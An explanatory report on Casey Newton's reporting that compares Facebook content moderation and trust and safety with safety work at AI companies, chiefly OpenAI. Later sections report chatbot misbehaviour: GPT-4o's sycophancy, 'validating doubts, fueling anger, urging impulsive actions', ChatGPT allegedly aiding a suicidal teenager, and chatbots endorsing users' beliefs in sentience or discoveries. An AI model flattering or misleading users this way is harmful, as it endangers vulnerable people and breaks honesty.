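# Casey Newton's comparisons of AI safety with social media trust and safety

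## Newton's reporting on content moderation, 2019 to 2022

Casey Newton is a technology journalist who reports on social media companies and, since late 2022, on AI companies. He was the Silicon Valley editor of The Verge, a technology news site, for many years before leaving to found the newsletter Platformer in October 2020. In the autumn of 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, he and the journalist Kevin Roose launched Hard Fork, a New York Times podcast. Newton recalled in *What was Hard Fork?* (2026) that the hosts pressed AI executives from the beginning on how they planned to build their systems safely. Hard Fork ended in September 2026, and the two announced a successor, Machine Gods, with the public radio network NPR. Newton discloses in his columns that his fiancé works at Anthropic, one of the AI companies he covers.

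In his coverage of AI, Newton has repeatedly asked whether AI companies will make the same mistakes as the social platforms. He learned about those mistakes largely from his earlier reporting, especially two 2019 investigations into the people who moderate Facebook.

Trust and safety is an online company's work to write and enforce rules against harmful content and conduct, and to protect users. Content moderation is the part of that work that involves deciding which posts to keep, remove or restrict. Policy enforcement is what a company does to put its published rules into practice. AI safety is work to prevent harm from AI systems, ranging from harm to a single user to catastrophic loss of control. An AI safety team is responsible for what its company's own product does, whereas moderators judge what other people post.

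Facebook's moderation workforce was large and mostly new when Newton began looking into it. The company had 4,500 moderators in May 2017, when its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced an expansion. By the end of 2018 it had more than 30,000 people working on safety and security, about half of them moderators. Most of the new moderators worked for outside contractors. In an interview on the radio programme Fresh Air, *For Facebook Content Moderators, Traumatizing Material Is A Job Hazard* (2019), Newton attributed the expansion to the 2016 US election, when Russian operatives used fake accounts on Facebook to spread inflammatory material and the company failed to notice.

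### Phoenix: "The Trauma Floor"

*The Trauma Floor* (Newton, 2019) drew on three months of interviews with a dozen current and former employees of Cognizant, a professional services firm that ran a Facebook moderation site with about 1,000 moderators in Phoenix, Arizona. All twelve had signed non-disclosure agreements, and Newton gave them pseudonyms. Moderators earned $15 an hour, $4 above the state's minimum wage. This came to $28,800 a year, while the median Facebook employee received $240,000 in salary, bonuses and stock.

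The article is most useful on how enforcement worked. A moderator whom Newton calls Miguel reviewed up to 400 posts a day and spent less than 30 seconds on each. He had to decide whether a post broke the rules and then pick the correct reason. If he correctly removed a post but picked the wrong reason, it counted as an error.

The rules came from several places. Facebook had public community standards, a longer internal version, and a 15,000-word commentary on hard cases that it had recently folded into the internal version. Official changes arrived every other Wednesday. Guidance on breaking news came almost daily, often through Workplace, Facebook's social network for businesses, which did not show posts in chronological order. Six workers told Newton they had made mistakes because an outdated instruction appeared at the top of their feed. When the rules did not cover a case, Cognizant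 managers discouraged staff from asking Facebook, and team leaders sometimes made up a rule.

Some distinctions in Facebook's moderation rules were very fine. Moderators left up "Autistic people should be sterilized" but removed the same sentence about men, because race and gender were protected characteristics and autism was not. In January 2019, Facebook told moderators to start allowing "I hate all men" from someone who had just been through a breakup. Newton said on Fresh Air that by the end of June, a moderator had told him autism was now protected too.

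Facebook judged all this work by a score it called accuracy. Each week it picked 50 or 60 of the roughly 1,500 decisions Miguel made, at random. A second Cognizant employee reviewed them, full-time Facebook staff audited some of those reviews, and the rate of agreement became the score. The target was 95 percent, and a moderator who fell below it could lose the job. Three or four disputed calls in a week were enough to miss the target. Even if a moderator's true rate of agreement with the auditors was 95 percent, chance alone would typically move the weekly score by about three points in either direction. Miguel, who told Newton "This number is fake," had a more basic objection, that the score measured agreement rather than correctness. If he and the auditor both allowed an obvious heroin sale, the system recorded a correct decision.

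Newton reported psychological harm among moderators. A trainee he calls Chloe had a panic attack after watching a video of a fatal stabbing, and continued to have them after she quit. Randy, who audited other moderators, said that colleagues had waited for him in the parking lot five or six times in a year to threaten him over his rulings, and that he began carrying a concealed gun to work. He was later diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and generalized anxiety disorder. He had also come to believe videos claiming that 9/11 was not a terrorist attack, and six moderators said that conspiracy theories were often well received at work. Cognizant offered counsellors for part of the day, a hotline and nine minutes of daily "wellness time", but the counselling ended when moderators left the job.

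### Tampa: "Bodies in Seats"

In June 2019 The Verge published Newton's second investigation, "Bodies in Seats", about Cognizant's site in Tampa, Florida, where 800 people moderated Facebook. He interviewed 12 of the site's current and former moderators and managers. Most again spoke under pseudonyms, but three former moderators let him use their names, as the technology news site Packt Hub noted. In doing so they broke their non-disclosure agreements, which no Facebook moderator in the United States had done for Newton before.

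One of the three, Shawn Speagle, described watching a video of teenagers beating an iguana to death, which stayed on the site. TheWrap's *Facebook Moderators Suffer ‘Sweatshop’ Work Conditions, Ex-Employee Says* reports that a manager had said leaving it up would help the authorities catch the culprits. Users kept reposting it, so Speagle kept seeing it. According to the local paper Creative Loafing Tampa Bay, he received a PTSD diagnosis in February 2019 and said the on-site counsellor had told him that he, the counsellor, did not really know how to help. Melynda Johnson described bathrooms fouled with blood and excrement, and other workers said they had found fingernails and pubic hair on their shared desks. Gizmodo Australia quoted a passage in which Michelle Bennetti told Newton that the work had made her anxious, withdrawn and depressed.

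In the gravest episode, a 42-year-old moderator had a heart attack at his desk on the night of 9 March 2018 and died. The building had no defibrillator. Colleagues spoke of the stress he had been under. Cognizant said there was "no indication that this medical condition was work related", and the colleagues' accounts could not establish whether it was.

Business Insider India's *Facebook and Cognizant get smeared by whistleblowers* reports, citing documents The Verge had seen, that Tampa's accuracy score was about 92 percent against a contractual target of 98. Phoenix had also scored about 92 percent when Newton wrote about it, though he reported a lower target for that site. By Facebook's own measure, neither site enforced the rules accurately enough to meet its target.

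### The companies' replies and the limits of interviews

Justin Osofsky, Facebook's vice president of global operations, gave the company's first reply in a post to employees that it then published, *Our Commitment to Our Content Reviewers* (2019). He said that contracts already required good facilities and psychological support, and that regular site visits and business reviews kept problems "the uncommon exception and never the norm". He promised a stricter audit programme. Cognizant told the trade publication CRN that it had investigated the issues in Phoenix and had already acted where necessary. On Tampa, it said it worked hard to provide a safe, clean and supportive workplace.

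Facebook also invited Newton to Phoenix, the first time it had let a reporter into one of its American moderation sites. Five volunteers told him that they felt safe and supported, while the man who ran the site sat beside them. One said that most of what moderators see is mild. This is compatible with what the other moderators told Newton, because the number of upsetting posts varied between moderators. He said on Fresh Air that an average moderator might see only a handful of very upsetting posts a day, while people in certain queues saw dozens or more than a hundred.

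Newton's interviews with a dozen people out of 1,000, and another dozen out of 800, cannot show how common PTSD was among moderators. Some of them had sought Newton out, and people with bad experiences have more reason to do that. The interviews also cannot separate the effect of the videos from the effect of a badly run office. *In Mod We Trust* (2019), a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, repeated a Reddit commenter's question about whether Newton had ever worked in a restaurant. The commenter's point was that people can use drugs and have sex at work without being traumatized. The blogger still thought that moderation sounded traumatic.

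The interviews are much stronger evidence about how the job was set up. Any employee would know the pay, the break times, the audit procedure and the software that tracked when workers were away from their desks, and Facebook did not dispute these details. A Facebook manager confirmed the tracking and called it standard for the industry. The interviews also bear on Osofsky's assurances, because Tampa workers said managers had the office thoroughly cleaned before Facebook's visits, and a source in Phoenix said new motivational posters went up the day before Newton arrived. If that is right, announced visits were a poor way for Facebook to learn what its contractors were doing.

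### What followed

In May 2019 Facebook announced a raise of $3 an hour for its American contractors. Newton called it a good start but not enough, and expected it to take effect only in the summer of 2020. On 30 October 2019 Cognizant said it would leave the part of the business that judged objectionable content, because the work did not fit its "strategic vision". The Verge's headline, *Facebook content moderation vendor quits the business after Verge investigations*, linked the decision to Newton's reporting, but Cognizant's statement did not. CRN reported that the exit meant 6,000 layoffs. According to The Verge (2019), the Phoenix and Tampa sites, where Newton had exposed the working conditions, were to close after 1 March 2020. Facebook kept using contractors and said it would add moderators at another site.

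The legal settlement is harder to credit to the articles, because Selena Scola, a former moderator in California, had sued Facebook in September 2018, five months before "The Trauma Floor" appeared. In May 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million. The settlement gave each moderator $1,000, covered treatment for those with a diagnosis, and allowed further damages of up to $50,000, according to NPR's *In Settlement, Facebook To Pay $52 Million To Content Moderators With PTSD* (2020). Facebook also agreed to provide one-on-one counselling during employment and admitted no wrongdoing. The settlement covered 11,250 contract moderators in Arizona, California, Florida and Texas, according to TheWrap's *Facebook to Pay $52 Million to Moderators Who Developed PTSD*, which works out to an average of about $4,600 each. The total was less than one percent of Facebook's $6.9 billion profit in the last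 quarter of 2018.

Similar accounts came from other places and contractors. The Guardian's *Revealed* described moderators in Berlin who said hate speech had pushed colleagues towards the far right, which resembles what Newton had heard in Phoenix. In April 2025, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism recalled reports of low pay, trauma and union-busting at a contractor in Kenya, and of similar conditions in Colombia. The contractor in Kenya rejected the reports about it as inaccurate. These accounts make it less likely that Newton had merely found two bad offices, but they don't show what share of moderators became ill.

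### The Haugen disclosures and Meta's research

Newton's 2019 sources knew how moderation affected moderators. In September 2021, Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave Congress and the press internal documents with evidence of what the company knew about its effects on everyone else, including research on Instagram and teenagers' mental health. She testified to the Senate on 5 October. Zuckerberg replied that several claims made at the hearing "don't make any sense" and defended the company's research teams, according to AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers. A spokeswoman stressed that Haugen had worked at Facebook for less than two years and had never attended a decision meeting with top executives. The Columbia Journalism Review pointed out that the spokeswoman's response did little to answer Haugen, since most of what she disclosed was Facebook's own research.

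Newton wrote several columns on the affair. He thought Haugen was wrong on some points but that Facebook should take the fears she had exposed seriously. Around the same time, the subtitle of another Platformer column contrasted Twitter, which was admitting and fixing its failures in public, with "other tech giants" that "hide from their internal researchers".

His later judgment was harsher. In March 2025, in Platformer's *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis*, he praised OpenAI for studying the emotional effects of ChatGPT and publishing the results openly. He had long wanted companies like Meta, as Facebook renamed itself in October 2021, to do more such research. After Haugen, he wrote, Meta had instead "done far less of it". The contrast with OpenAI implies that Meta also published less, but he didn't state this, and he gave no figures.

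Two former Meta researchers have since supplied evidence that points the same way. Sattizahn (2025), in written answers to the Senate, said that with rare exceptions Meta's lawyers reviewed and edited every research report he published there after the Haugen disclosures. They told him that some studies could not go ahead because it would be "risky" for Meta to know the results. Savage (2025) said that lawyers had stopped her from doing original research on harm to children in virtual reality, so she read public app reviews instead. Both described a fear of liability: once Meta had documented a problem, it might have to remove a large group of engaged users. (Engagement, meaning how often and how long people use a product, is something these companies measure and often design for.)

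Meta called the examples cherry-picked and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues at Reality Labs, its virtual reality division, according to TechYes' *Meta whistleblowers hearing virtual reality*. Sattizahn called the figure "a lie by avoidance", because his complaint was about what lawyers cut from studies. He has a point, since the number of approvals doesn't show how many studies were refused or edited. But neither researcher's testimony includes a before-and-after count of Meta's research, so it supports the claim that lawyers filtered the research heavily after 2021 better than the claim of "far less" research. The testimony also suggests that a company hurt by leaks of its research on harm may decide to do less of it.

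### Four questions for judging a company

This reporting suggests four questions to ask any company that says its product is safe. The grouping is this report's, not Newton's.

- Does the company enforce its written rules? The thing to look for is a measure of enforcement that could come out badly, checked by someone other than the people it grades.
- Who bears the cost of safety work? In Phoenix it fell on contractors, but users can pay as well. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights (2024) linked outsourcing to companies' neglect of the misuse of their platforms in countries such as Myanmar and Ethiopia, and said that Facebook had expanded into distant markets without enough moderators who knew the local languages.
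- What does the company know about the harm it causes, and what does it publish? These can come apart in two ways, since a company may keep findings secret or may avoid making them.
- Who outside the company can hold it to account? In 2019 Newton said that large technology companies "are not really accountable to us in any way", and he had some hope for the independent board that Facebook was then designing to rule on disputed posts. Five years after the Oversight Board's creation, the headline on his Platformer column about it was "Where Meta's biggest experiment in governance went wrong".

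## First comparisons with AI companies, 2023 to July 2025

### OpenAI's rule on political campaigning

Newton's 2019 articles described a gap between Facebook's written rules and what its moderators managed to enforce. In 2023 he saw a similar gap at OpenAI. He wrote in the subheading of Platformer's *How platforms can make our politics resilient to AI* that the company "isn't enforcing its rules" but that "other platforms may protect us from its mistakes". He was already treating OpenAI as a platform when he wrote "other platforms".

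OpenAI at first banned political campaigns from using ChatGPT. Kim Malfacini, who worked on the company's product policy, called that ban "exceedingly broad", and in March 2023 OpenAI replaced it with narrower rules. The Washington Post described them in *AI could be used in the 2024 election from disinformation to ads* (2023). A candidate could use ChatGPT to revise a stump speech, but not to write 100,000 different emails to 100,000 voters. A political group could build a chatbot that encouraged people to vote, but not one that stood in for a candidate. Campaigns also could not use ChatGPT to write material aimed at particular groups of voters.

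When the Post's reporters asked for material of that last kind, ChatGPT wrote a message urging suburban women in their 40s to vote for Trump and listed ten of Biden's policies to win over a city-dweller in their 20s. Malfacini told the Post in June that such messages broke the rules and that OpenAI was working on better safeguards, but ChatGPT was still writing them more than two months later.

OpenAI did police some political uses. Semafor reported that it had clashed with FiscalNote, a Washington company, over how FiscalNote described its products, one of which sends targeted messages to elected officials. OpenAI also said it was building a classifier, a program that would flag requests for large volumes of campaign text. *Clarification regarding political/electoral use of GPT products*, a forum post, quotes a New York Times interview in which Malfacini said "it's the scaled use that we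 are trying to disallow". The Post's test could not show whether OpenAI caught accounts that asked for 100,000 messages, even if it let single messages through. But the rules covered targeted messages as well as bulk ones, and OpenAI told the Post how it planned to enforce them without showing that it had done so.

Others drew the comparison with content moderation. Engadget's *ChatGPT is easily exploited for political messaging despite OpenAI's policies* likened OpenAI's trouble to that of the social media platforms before it. In the Stanford Law School podcast episode *MC “Weekly” Update 9/6*, the legal scholar Evelyn Douek said she had repeated the Post's test with the same result, and that a company's real rule is the one it enforces. But her co-host Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, thought companies should promise nothing about political content, because nobody could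 keep such a promise and a serious campaign would run an open-source model on its own computers anyway. The press coverage reminded him of 2015 and 2016, when newspapers wrote up whatever they disliked on social media. Douek agreed that people were overrating the danger, but objected to companies taking credit for a responsible policy they did not apply.

Newton had good reason to hope that other platforms would help, because much campaign material reaches voters through Facebook, YouTube and similar services, which have their own election rules. In January 2024, he noted in Platformer's *OpenAI makes an election plan* that the big platforms all had policies against passing off fake audio or video of a candidate as real. He also gave reasons to doubt that these policies would be enough. Some platforms had laid off election staff, X had denounced content moderation, and the US government had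 stopped sharing information with platforms. On Facebook, deepfakes of Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, were viewed up to 400,000 times before Meta took them down. Platforms also could do nothing about OpenAI's own example of a forbidden use, because it involved 100,000 individual emails, which don't pass through a social network.

Newton's January column was fairly warm about OpenAI. He thought the company had learned from how platforms handled elections, and he credited it for banning some uses before they caused a disaster, probably at a cost of millions in revenue. He warned that "establishing a policy is only half the battle", but the lapses he listed were YouTube's and Facebook's. He did not mention that OpenAI's ban on building campaign products dated from March 2023, or that the Post had found that OpenAI was not enforcing a related rule. Researchers at the Mozilla Foundation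 later used an ordinary ChatGPT subscription to produce personalized campaign ads in about five minutes. The Information's *OpenAI Overhauls Content Moderation Efforts as Elections Loom* reported that OpenAI had also apparently given up a months-long search for a new head of trust and safety.

By 2026 OpenAI had moved closer to the line Malfacini had described. Its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* prohibits "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, and violators risk restrictions on their accounts. That should be easier to enforce, because a large volume of messages is visible in an account's activity, while a single persuasive paragraph looks much like any other marketing copy.

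### Two studies of ChatGPT and loneliness

In March 2025 Newton shifted his focus from what people might do with ChatGPT to how heavy use might affect them. His Platformer column covered two new studies by researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. At the top he repeated his disclosure that his partner worked at Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, and noted that The New York Times, which published his podcast, was suing OpenAI. He praised OpenAI in this column despite those interests, though his criticism of the company elsewhere is consistent with them.

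Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, looked at ordinary use. They had a language model check more than 3 million conversations for signs of emotional involvement, such as a user seeking support or ChatGPT using a pet name. No person read the conversations. The study concentrated on people who talked to ChatGPT aloud, in its Advanced Voice Mode. The researchers compared a random group of these people with "power users", who had ranked among the 1,000 heaviest users of that mode on at least one day. They also offered both groups a survey and received 4,076 responses. (Newton wrote that the researchers had analysed more than 4 million conversations from those 4,076 people. The researchers' own figure is lower, and the conversations came from the wider groups, not just from people who had answered the survey.)

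Even among power users, most rarely or never showed any given sign. The top tenth showed the signs regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. The two groups gave similar survey answers, and only a minority of each considered ChatGPT a friend.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial that recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 finished. The researchers asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. By the end, participants were on average slightly less lonely but socialized slightly less. Those who had spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, socialized less, and scored higher on emotional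 dependence and on compulsive or otherwise problematic use.

The researchers randomized the voice and the topic but let people decide how long to talk, so randomization does not show that this last result is causal. They adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, so the result is not simply due to lonely people using ChatGPT more. Still, someone who lost a job or a partner during those four weeks might have become lonelier and also talked to a chatbot more. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so the small average changes could reflect the season or the holidays. The link was also modest. The correlation between total time and the change in socializing was −0.217, so time accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in that change.

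Newton told his readers most of this. He quoted Jason Phang of OpenAI, who called the results "correlations from a preliminary study", and said they did not show that heavy use directly causes loneliness. He took the results to suggest that lonely people seek out bots. A few paragraphs later, though, he described the danger as chatbots pulling people away from human connections, which would mean the causation runs the other way. The data are compatible with either explanation or both.

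The trial supports one part of the worry about engagement. People with the engaging voice talked for an average of 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 4.35 for people with text. The researchers had assigned the modes at random, so the design probably caused the difference. Its effect on well-being is less clear. For the same amount of time, users of either voice were less lonely and less dependent than users of text. Newton mentioned this benefit and noted that it shrank with heavier use.

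### Classifiers, nudges and pricing

Newton proposed that companies look for early signs of an unhealthy relationship with a chatbot, and thought OpenAI's classifiers were a promising way to detect them. He also suggested borrowing "nudges" from social networks, which are reminders for people who spend several hours a day in an app. He wanted lawmakers to warn companies against getting lonely users hooked and then raising the price of the relationship. He was referring to companion apps such as Replika and Nomi, which charge subscriptions for longer "memories" and sell extras such as AI "selfies".

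These proposals go further than the studies support. Phang and colleagues described their classifiers as a source of statistics about patterns of use, and expected them to misjudge some conversations. Such statistics can show that a small group accounts for most emotional use, but a company that wants to intervene with individual users needs to know how often it will misjudge them. The heaviest user in the trial averaged under 28 minutes a day, so its results don't cover people who spend several hours a day. Both studies were about ChatGPT, which Newton considered less of a concern than the companion apps.

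Fang and colleagues suggested another remedy, a chatbot that becomes more distant the longer someone uses it and encourages them to see other people. Their own results give some reason to doubt that a colder chatbot would help lonely people. Among people who talked to the chatbot longer each day, those who used the neutral, professional voice socialized less and had more problematic use than those who used text.

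Reminders about time also don't change what the chatbot tells people. A month after the mental health column, in Platformer's *The AIs are trying too hard to be your friend*, Newton wrote about sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to go too far in telling users what they want to hear. Social networks mostly choose which of other people's posts to show, whereas a chatbot company trains the model that flatters users. It can therefore train the model to behave differently, a remedy that Facebook's moderators never had.

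### Late acknowledgement and average harm

Newton ended the March column by criticizing social networks for having "waited far too long" to admit that overuse goes very badly for "some meaningful percentage" of their users. Yet he had opened it by saying that the evidence about social media and well-being was unsettled. The US Surgeon General warned in 2023 that social networks can harm young people's mental health, while some studies have found no measurable effect on the population.

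The two statements are compatible because an average can stay the same while a small group is seriously harmed, especially if other people benefit. Newton's charge therefore does not need proof of average harm. ChatGPT had more than 400 million weekly users in early 2025. If it seriously harmed one in a thousand, that would be more than 400,000 people, and a survey that reported only averages would probably miss them. Phang and colleagues made the same point about their own subject, and urged companies to study the heaviest users.

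Blaming overuse is a causal claim, and a group of unhappy heavy users does not establish it, for the reasons that apply to the ChatGPT trial. The argument also needs a number for "meaningful percentage," which Newton did not give. Finally, it requires that the companies knew about the harm or could have found out. The Haugen disclosures are some evidence of that for Facebook.

A weaker version of the charge is easier to defend. A company that can see some of its users in trouble should study them and publish what it finds, even while the cause is in dispute. A company with millions of conversations on its servers has the means to do this. The weaker version also explains why Newton could praise OpenAI for publishing results that settled so little. OpenAI employees helped write both papers, so he was praising the company's candour rather than outside scrutiny. In October 2025 the company published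 estimates of how many of its users show signs of a mental health crisis.

### TrustCon, July 2025

In March Newton had treated social networks as a source of both safety practices to borrow and mistakes to avoid. By July, reporting from TrustCon, the profession's annual conference, he described trust and safety as in decline in Platformer's *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?* Meta, Google, Microsoft and other companies had repeatedly laid off staff, and platforms had rolled back policies against hate speech and propaganda. Meta had added exceptions to its rules allowing hate speech against women, immigrants and transgender people, which Newton thought it did to please President Trump. The cuts had begun earlier. Harris (2024), who had worked on election interference and responsible AI at Meta until 2023, told the Senate that his old teams no longer existed.

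Newton named several causes, including pressure from conservative politicians and Elon Musk's example at X. He also blamed the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's 2022 law that requires large platforms to assess and reduce risks and undergo audits. He saw clear benefits in the law, but thought it had helped turn an idealistic effort to promote human rights into "a dull compliance regime". In the United States, where the law required much less, he thought platforms could simply relax. He feared that trust and safety would come to resemble human resources, a department that claims to be there for people but mostly protects the company from legal trouble.

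Newton's main complaint was that leaders in trust and safety had stayed silent. He wrote that he had waited more than half a year for one of them to quit, write an op-ed or speak to a reporter on the record. At TrustCon he found panels on age checks and automated moderation. Charlotte Willner, who runs the professional association behind the conference, told him, "The entire point of this industry is that nobody is supposed to see you."

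Dozens of readers wrote in, some grateful and some furious, and Newton printed their objections in Platformer's *Trust and safety workers on why they're not speaking out*. Several said he was blaming the wrong people, since executives had made the decisions. Workers feared that they would lose their jobs for speaking out and that nobody else would hire them, because the industry was shrinking and the big platforms had all moved in the same political direction. They also feared for their safety. Several mentioned the harassment of Yoel Roth after he quit as Twitter's head of trust and safety, and one worried that the US government would use lists of people who had spoken out. Others doubted that speaking out would change anything. Chris Roberts, a trust and safety leader, argued that the work "can only be successful" behind the scenes, where people write enforcement guidance and press for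 users' safety.

A worker at a large platform defended the DSA, arguing in effect that the law "raises the floor" without lowering the ceiling and that the idealism whose loss Newton regretted had not worked. Newton's own account partly supports this reply, since he had described platforms relaxing where the law demanded least. He did not compare how well users fared in Europe and the United States, so the point remains unproven. Still, a company whose politics change can drop an ideal more easily than a legal duty.

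Roberts's argument is harder to assess from outside. If the best safety work is invisible, outsiders can't tell a team that quietly prevents harm from one that has given up. Newton could see the silence but not the arguments inside the companies. This is a reason to want audits, which don't depend on anyone risking their career.

### Trust and safety as a model for AI labs

Newton did not apply the TrustCon columns to AI labs, but they are relevant because the labs had been borrowing from social media platforms. OpenAI had hired people from Meta and Twitter to avoid their former employers' mistakes, according to the Post's 2023 report, and Malfacini, who helped write the campaign rules, worked on a team called trust and safety. A lab can copy a platform's rules, classifiers and job titles, but the retreat of 2025 suggests that these last only as long as executives want them, unless someone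 outside the company can require them.

In Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*, from the summer of 2025, Newton explicitly compared the political pressure on AI labs with the pressure that had worked on social media platforms. He recalled that Meta had stopped fact-checking political speech after politicians complained, and wrote that the same tactics were now moving to AI chatbots. He noted that no leader of an AI lab had stood up for their company's right to free expression.

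Employees of AI labs had been more outspoken than their counterparts at the platforms. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on keeping advanced AI under control, criticized the company's priorities when he resigned in May 2024 (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). AI lab employees may also have had more leverage. In Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, Newton recalled that most of OpenAI's staff had threatened to quit in 2023 unless the board brought back Sam Altman, the chief executive it had fired, and that he returned. Trust and safety workers told Newton that they had no such power over their employers. OpenAI's staff had that power but used it to bring back Altman, and most of them seemed content to stay when Leike and other safety researchers left.

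## Chatbots, Sora and child safety, August 2025 to August 2026

### The Raine lawsuit and ChatGPT's parental controls

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Adam had started using ChatGPT for homework and later told it about his suicidal thoughts. His parents said it sometimes gave him crisis resources but often did not, and that it helped him when he asked about methods. Fortune (2025) quoted their claim that his death was "the predictable result of deliberate design choices". In October they also alleged that OpenAI had told the model not to "change or quit the conversation" when users discussed self-harm. OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied responsibility, according to PolitiFact. Seven other parties sued the company in November.

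In March, Newton had written about how chatbots could cause a mental health crisis. By the end of the summer, the subheading of another Platformer column was "The chatbot mental health crisis is here".

Hours before a Senate hearing in September, OpenAI promised new protections for teenagers, including parental controls. Fortune (2025) quoted Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, as saying that this tactic, a splashy announcement just before a damaging hearing, is one Meta "uses all the time."

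When the controls arrived on 29 September, Newton wrote in Platformer's *ChatGPT adds parental controls* that OpenAI was "speedrunning the regulatory backlash" against social media. Lawmakers had taken more than a decade to examine how the design of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube could put young people at risk, but ChatGPT was less than three years old.

The controls require a parent and a teenager to link their accounts. ChatGPT then checks for signs that the teenager is considering self-harm and sends any such conversation to a team of full-time OpenAI employees. If the employees think the teenager is at risk, they alert the parent by phone, email or app notification, without sharing the teenager's exact words. Parents can also restrict answers about subjects such as dieting, sexuality and dangerous activities. Teenagers can turn the controls off, according to Axios' *How OpenAI's new ChatGPT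 parental controls work* (2025).

Newton thought the alerts "could absolutely save lives" and noted that no other chatbot maker had them. But he complained that OpenAI had pushed some of the responsibility for safety onto parents, as Meta, Snap and TikTok had done with settings that parents must keep relearning. He also thought the harm was largely "a product problem". Once or twice a week he heard from someone who believed that ChatGPT had become sentient or had helped them make a great scientific discovery, and he pointed out that such claims appear in ChatGPT's own responses.

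### OpenAI's figures on users in distress

On 27 October 2025 OpenAI estimated that, in any week, 0.07 percent of ChatGPT users show signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15 percent show heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, and 0.15 percent express suicidal intent. Newton converted these percentages into numbers of people in Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so 0.07 percent is at least 560,000 people and 0.15 percent is at least 1.2 million. The groups can overlap, so adding the three figures would overstate the total.

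OpenAI's figures show how many people in trouble talk to ChatGPT, and therefore how many a bad response could reach. Newton distinguished this from the number of people ChatGPT has harmed. He noted that nearly a quarter of Americans have a mental illness in a given year, and said the open question was how far chatbots cause or worsen such conditions. The figures don't settle that question, because they don't include a comparison with similar people who don't use a chatbot.

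OpenAI also said that ChatGPT's answers in such conversations now fell short of the company's own standards 65 to 80 percent less often than in August. In a separate check, 170 physicians and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses and found 39 to 52 percent fewer bad ones than with GPT-4o, an older model. Both results are relative, and Newton's column does not give the underlying failure rate, so the figures don't show how many of those 1.2 million people got a bad answer.

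OpenAI, to its credit, disclosed that the clinicians disagreed as much as 29 percent of the time about whether a response was desirable. That disagreement makes any single percentage for "good" responses doubtful. Facebook's accuracy score had a related weakness because it treated agreement with an auditor as correctness, though Newton did not make this comparison.

Newton welcomed the research and hoped OpenAI would publish new data within a year showing whether fewer users were in trouble. But he doubted that the company could be sincere about its stated aims. OpenAI had given an example of how ChatGPT should now answer someone who prefers it to people. In the example, ChatGPT praised human connection, then ended by asking what made talking to it easier or better. Newton observed that this invited the user to keep talking and to compliment the chatbot.

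Newton's wider objection was about OpenAI's business. He wrote that while the company tried to reduce emotional dependence in some distressed users, it would be working to increase everyone's dependence on its products for work, entertainment and browsing. He expected some AI companies to eventually see emotional dependence as evidence that "the product is working as intended".

This objection treats two kinds of dependence as one. Someone who can't do their job without ChatGPT may be no worse off than someone who can't do it without a search engine. The objection holds only if the same features produce both kinds, and Newton cited some evidence that they do. Stanford researchers had more than 1,000 volunteers discuss real and hypothetical situations with chatbots, some of which the researchers had modified to be less agreeable. People who received sycophantic answers felt more justified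 in their behaviour and were less willing to make up after an argument. They also trusted the chatbot more when it endorsed what they had done, and said they were more likely to ask it for advice again. A company that trains its model on what users prefer therefore has a reason to keep some flattery. However, the study measured what people said they would do, and did not track whether they became dependent over the long term.

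OpenAI chose what to measure and when to publish. In *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, Belli (2026) drew a lesson about this from social media. Belli, who co-founded Twitter's machine learning ethics team, recalled that platforms began giving outside researchers access to internal data around 2017. No US law required this, so the companies could withdraw access at any time.

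### Retiring GPT-4o

GPT-4o was the model most closely associated with these problems. An update in April 2025 made it markedly more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledged that the model had been "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions", and the company began withdrawing the update after three days. In August OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o in favour of GPT-5, but brought it back after users objected. One lesson Newton drew, in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, was that it is hard to change a product that hundreds of millions of people use.

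OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026. In the subheading of Platformer's *Why GPT-4o had to go*, Newton called it the company's "most dangerous model" and wrote that the tensions it had exposed "remain as tricky as ever". OpenAI wrote that retiring old models let it concentrate on the ones most people used, and that some users would find the loss frustrating.

Some evidence suggests that GPT-4o was unusually dangerous. The Decoder reported that the Human Line Project, a support group for victims, had collected about 300 cases of delusions related to chatbots, most of them involving GPT-4o. But GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for more than a year, so it would probably account for the most cases even if it were no worse than other models. A researcher at Syracuse University found clear emotional attachment in about 27 percent of posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o. Lawyers for the victims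 compared the model to social media sites that draw people into rabbit holes of disturbing content.

The failed retirement is a stronger point in Newton's favour. He had criticized social networks for waiting too long to admit that overuse hurt some people. He did not spell out that attachment makes waiting worse, because the longer a company keeps such a model running, the more people will be distressed when the company retires it.

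### A feed, an app platform and Facebook's precedent

While OpenAI dealt with the lawsuits, it also added products that reminded Newton of Facebook. The first was Pulse, which researched topics overnight based on a user's chats and connected apps and presented the results as cards each morning. In the subheading of Platformer's *ChatGPT develops a Pulse* (September 2025), Newton described it as "a new feed to scroll" and asked, "Sound familiar?" He was more positive in the column itself, where he called Pulse a notable step towards assistants that work continuously in the background.

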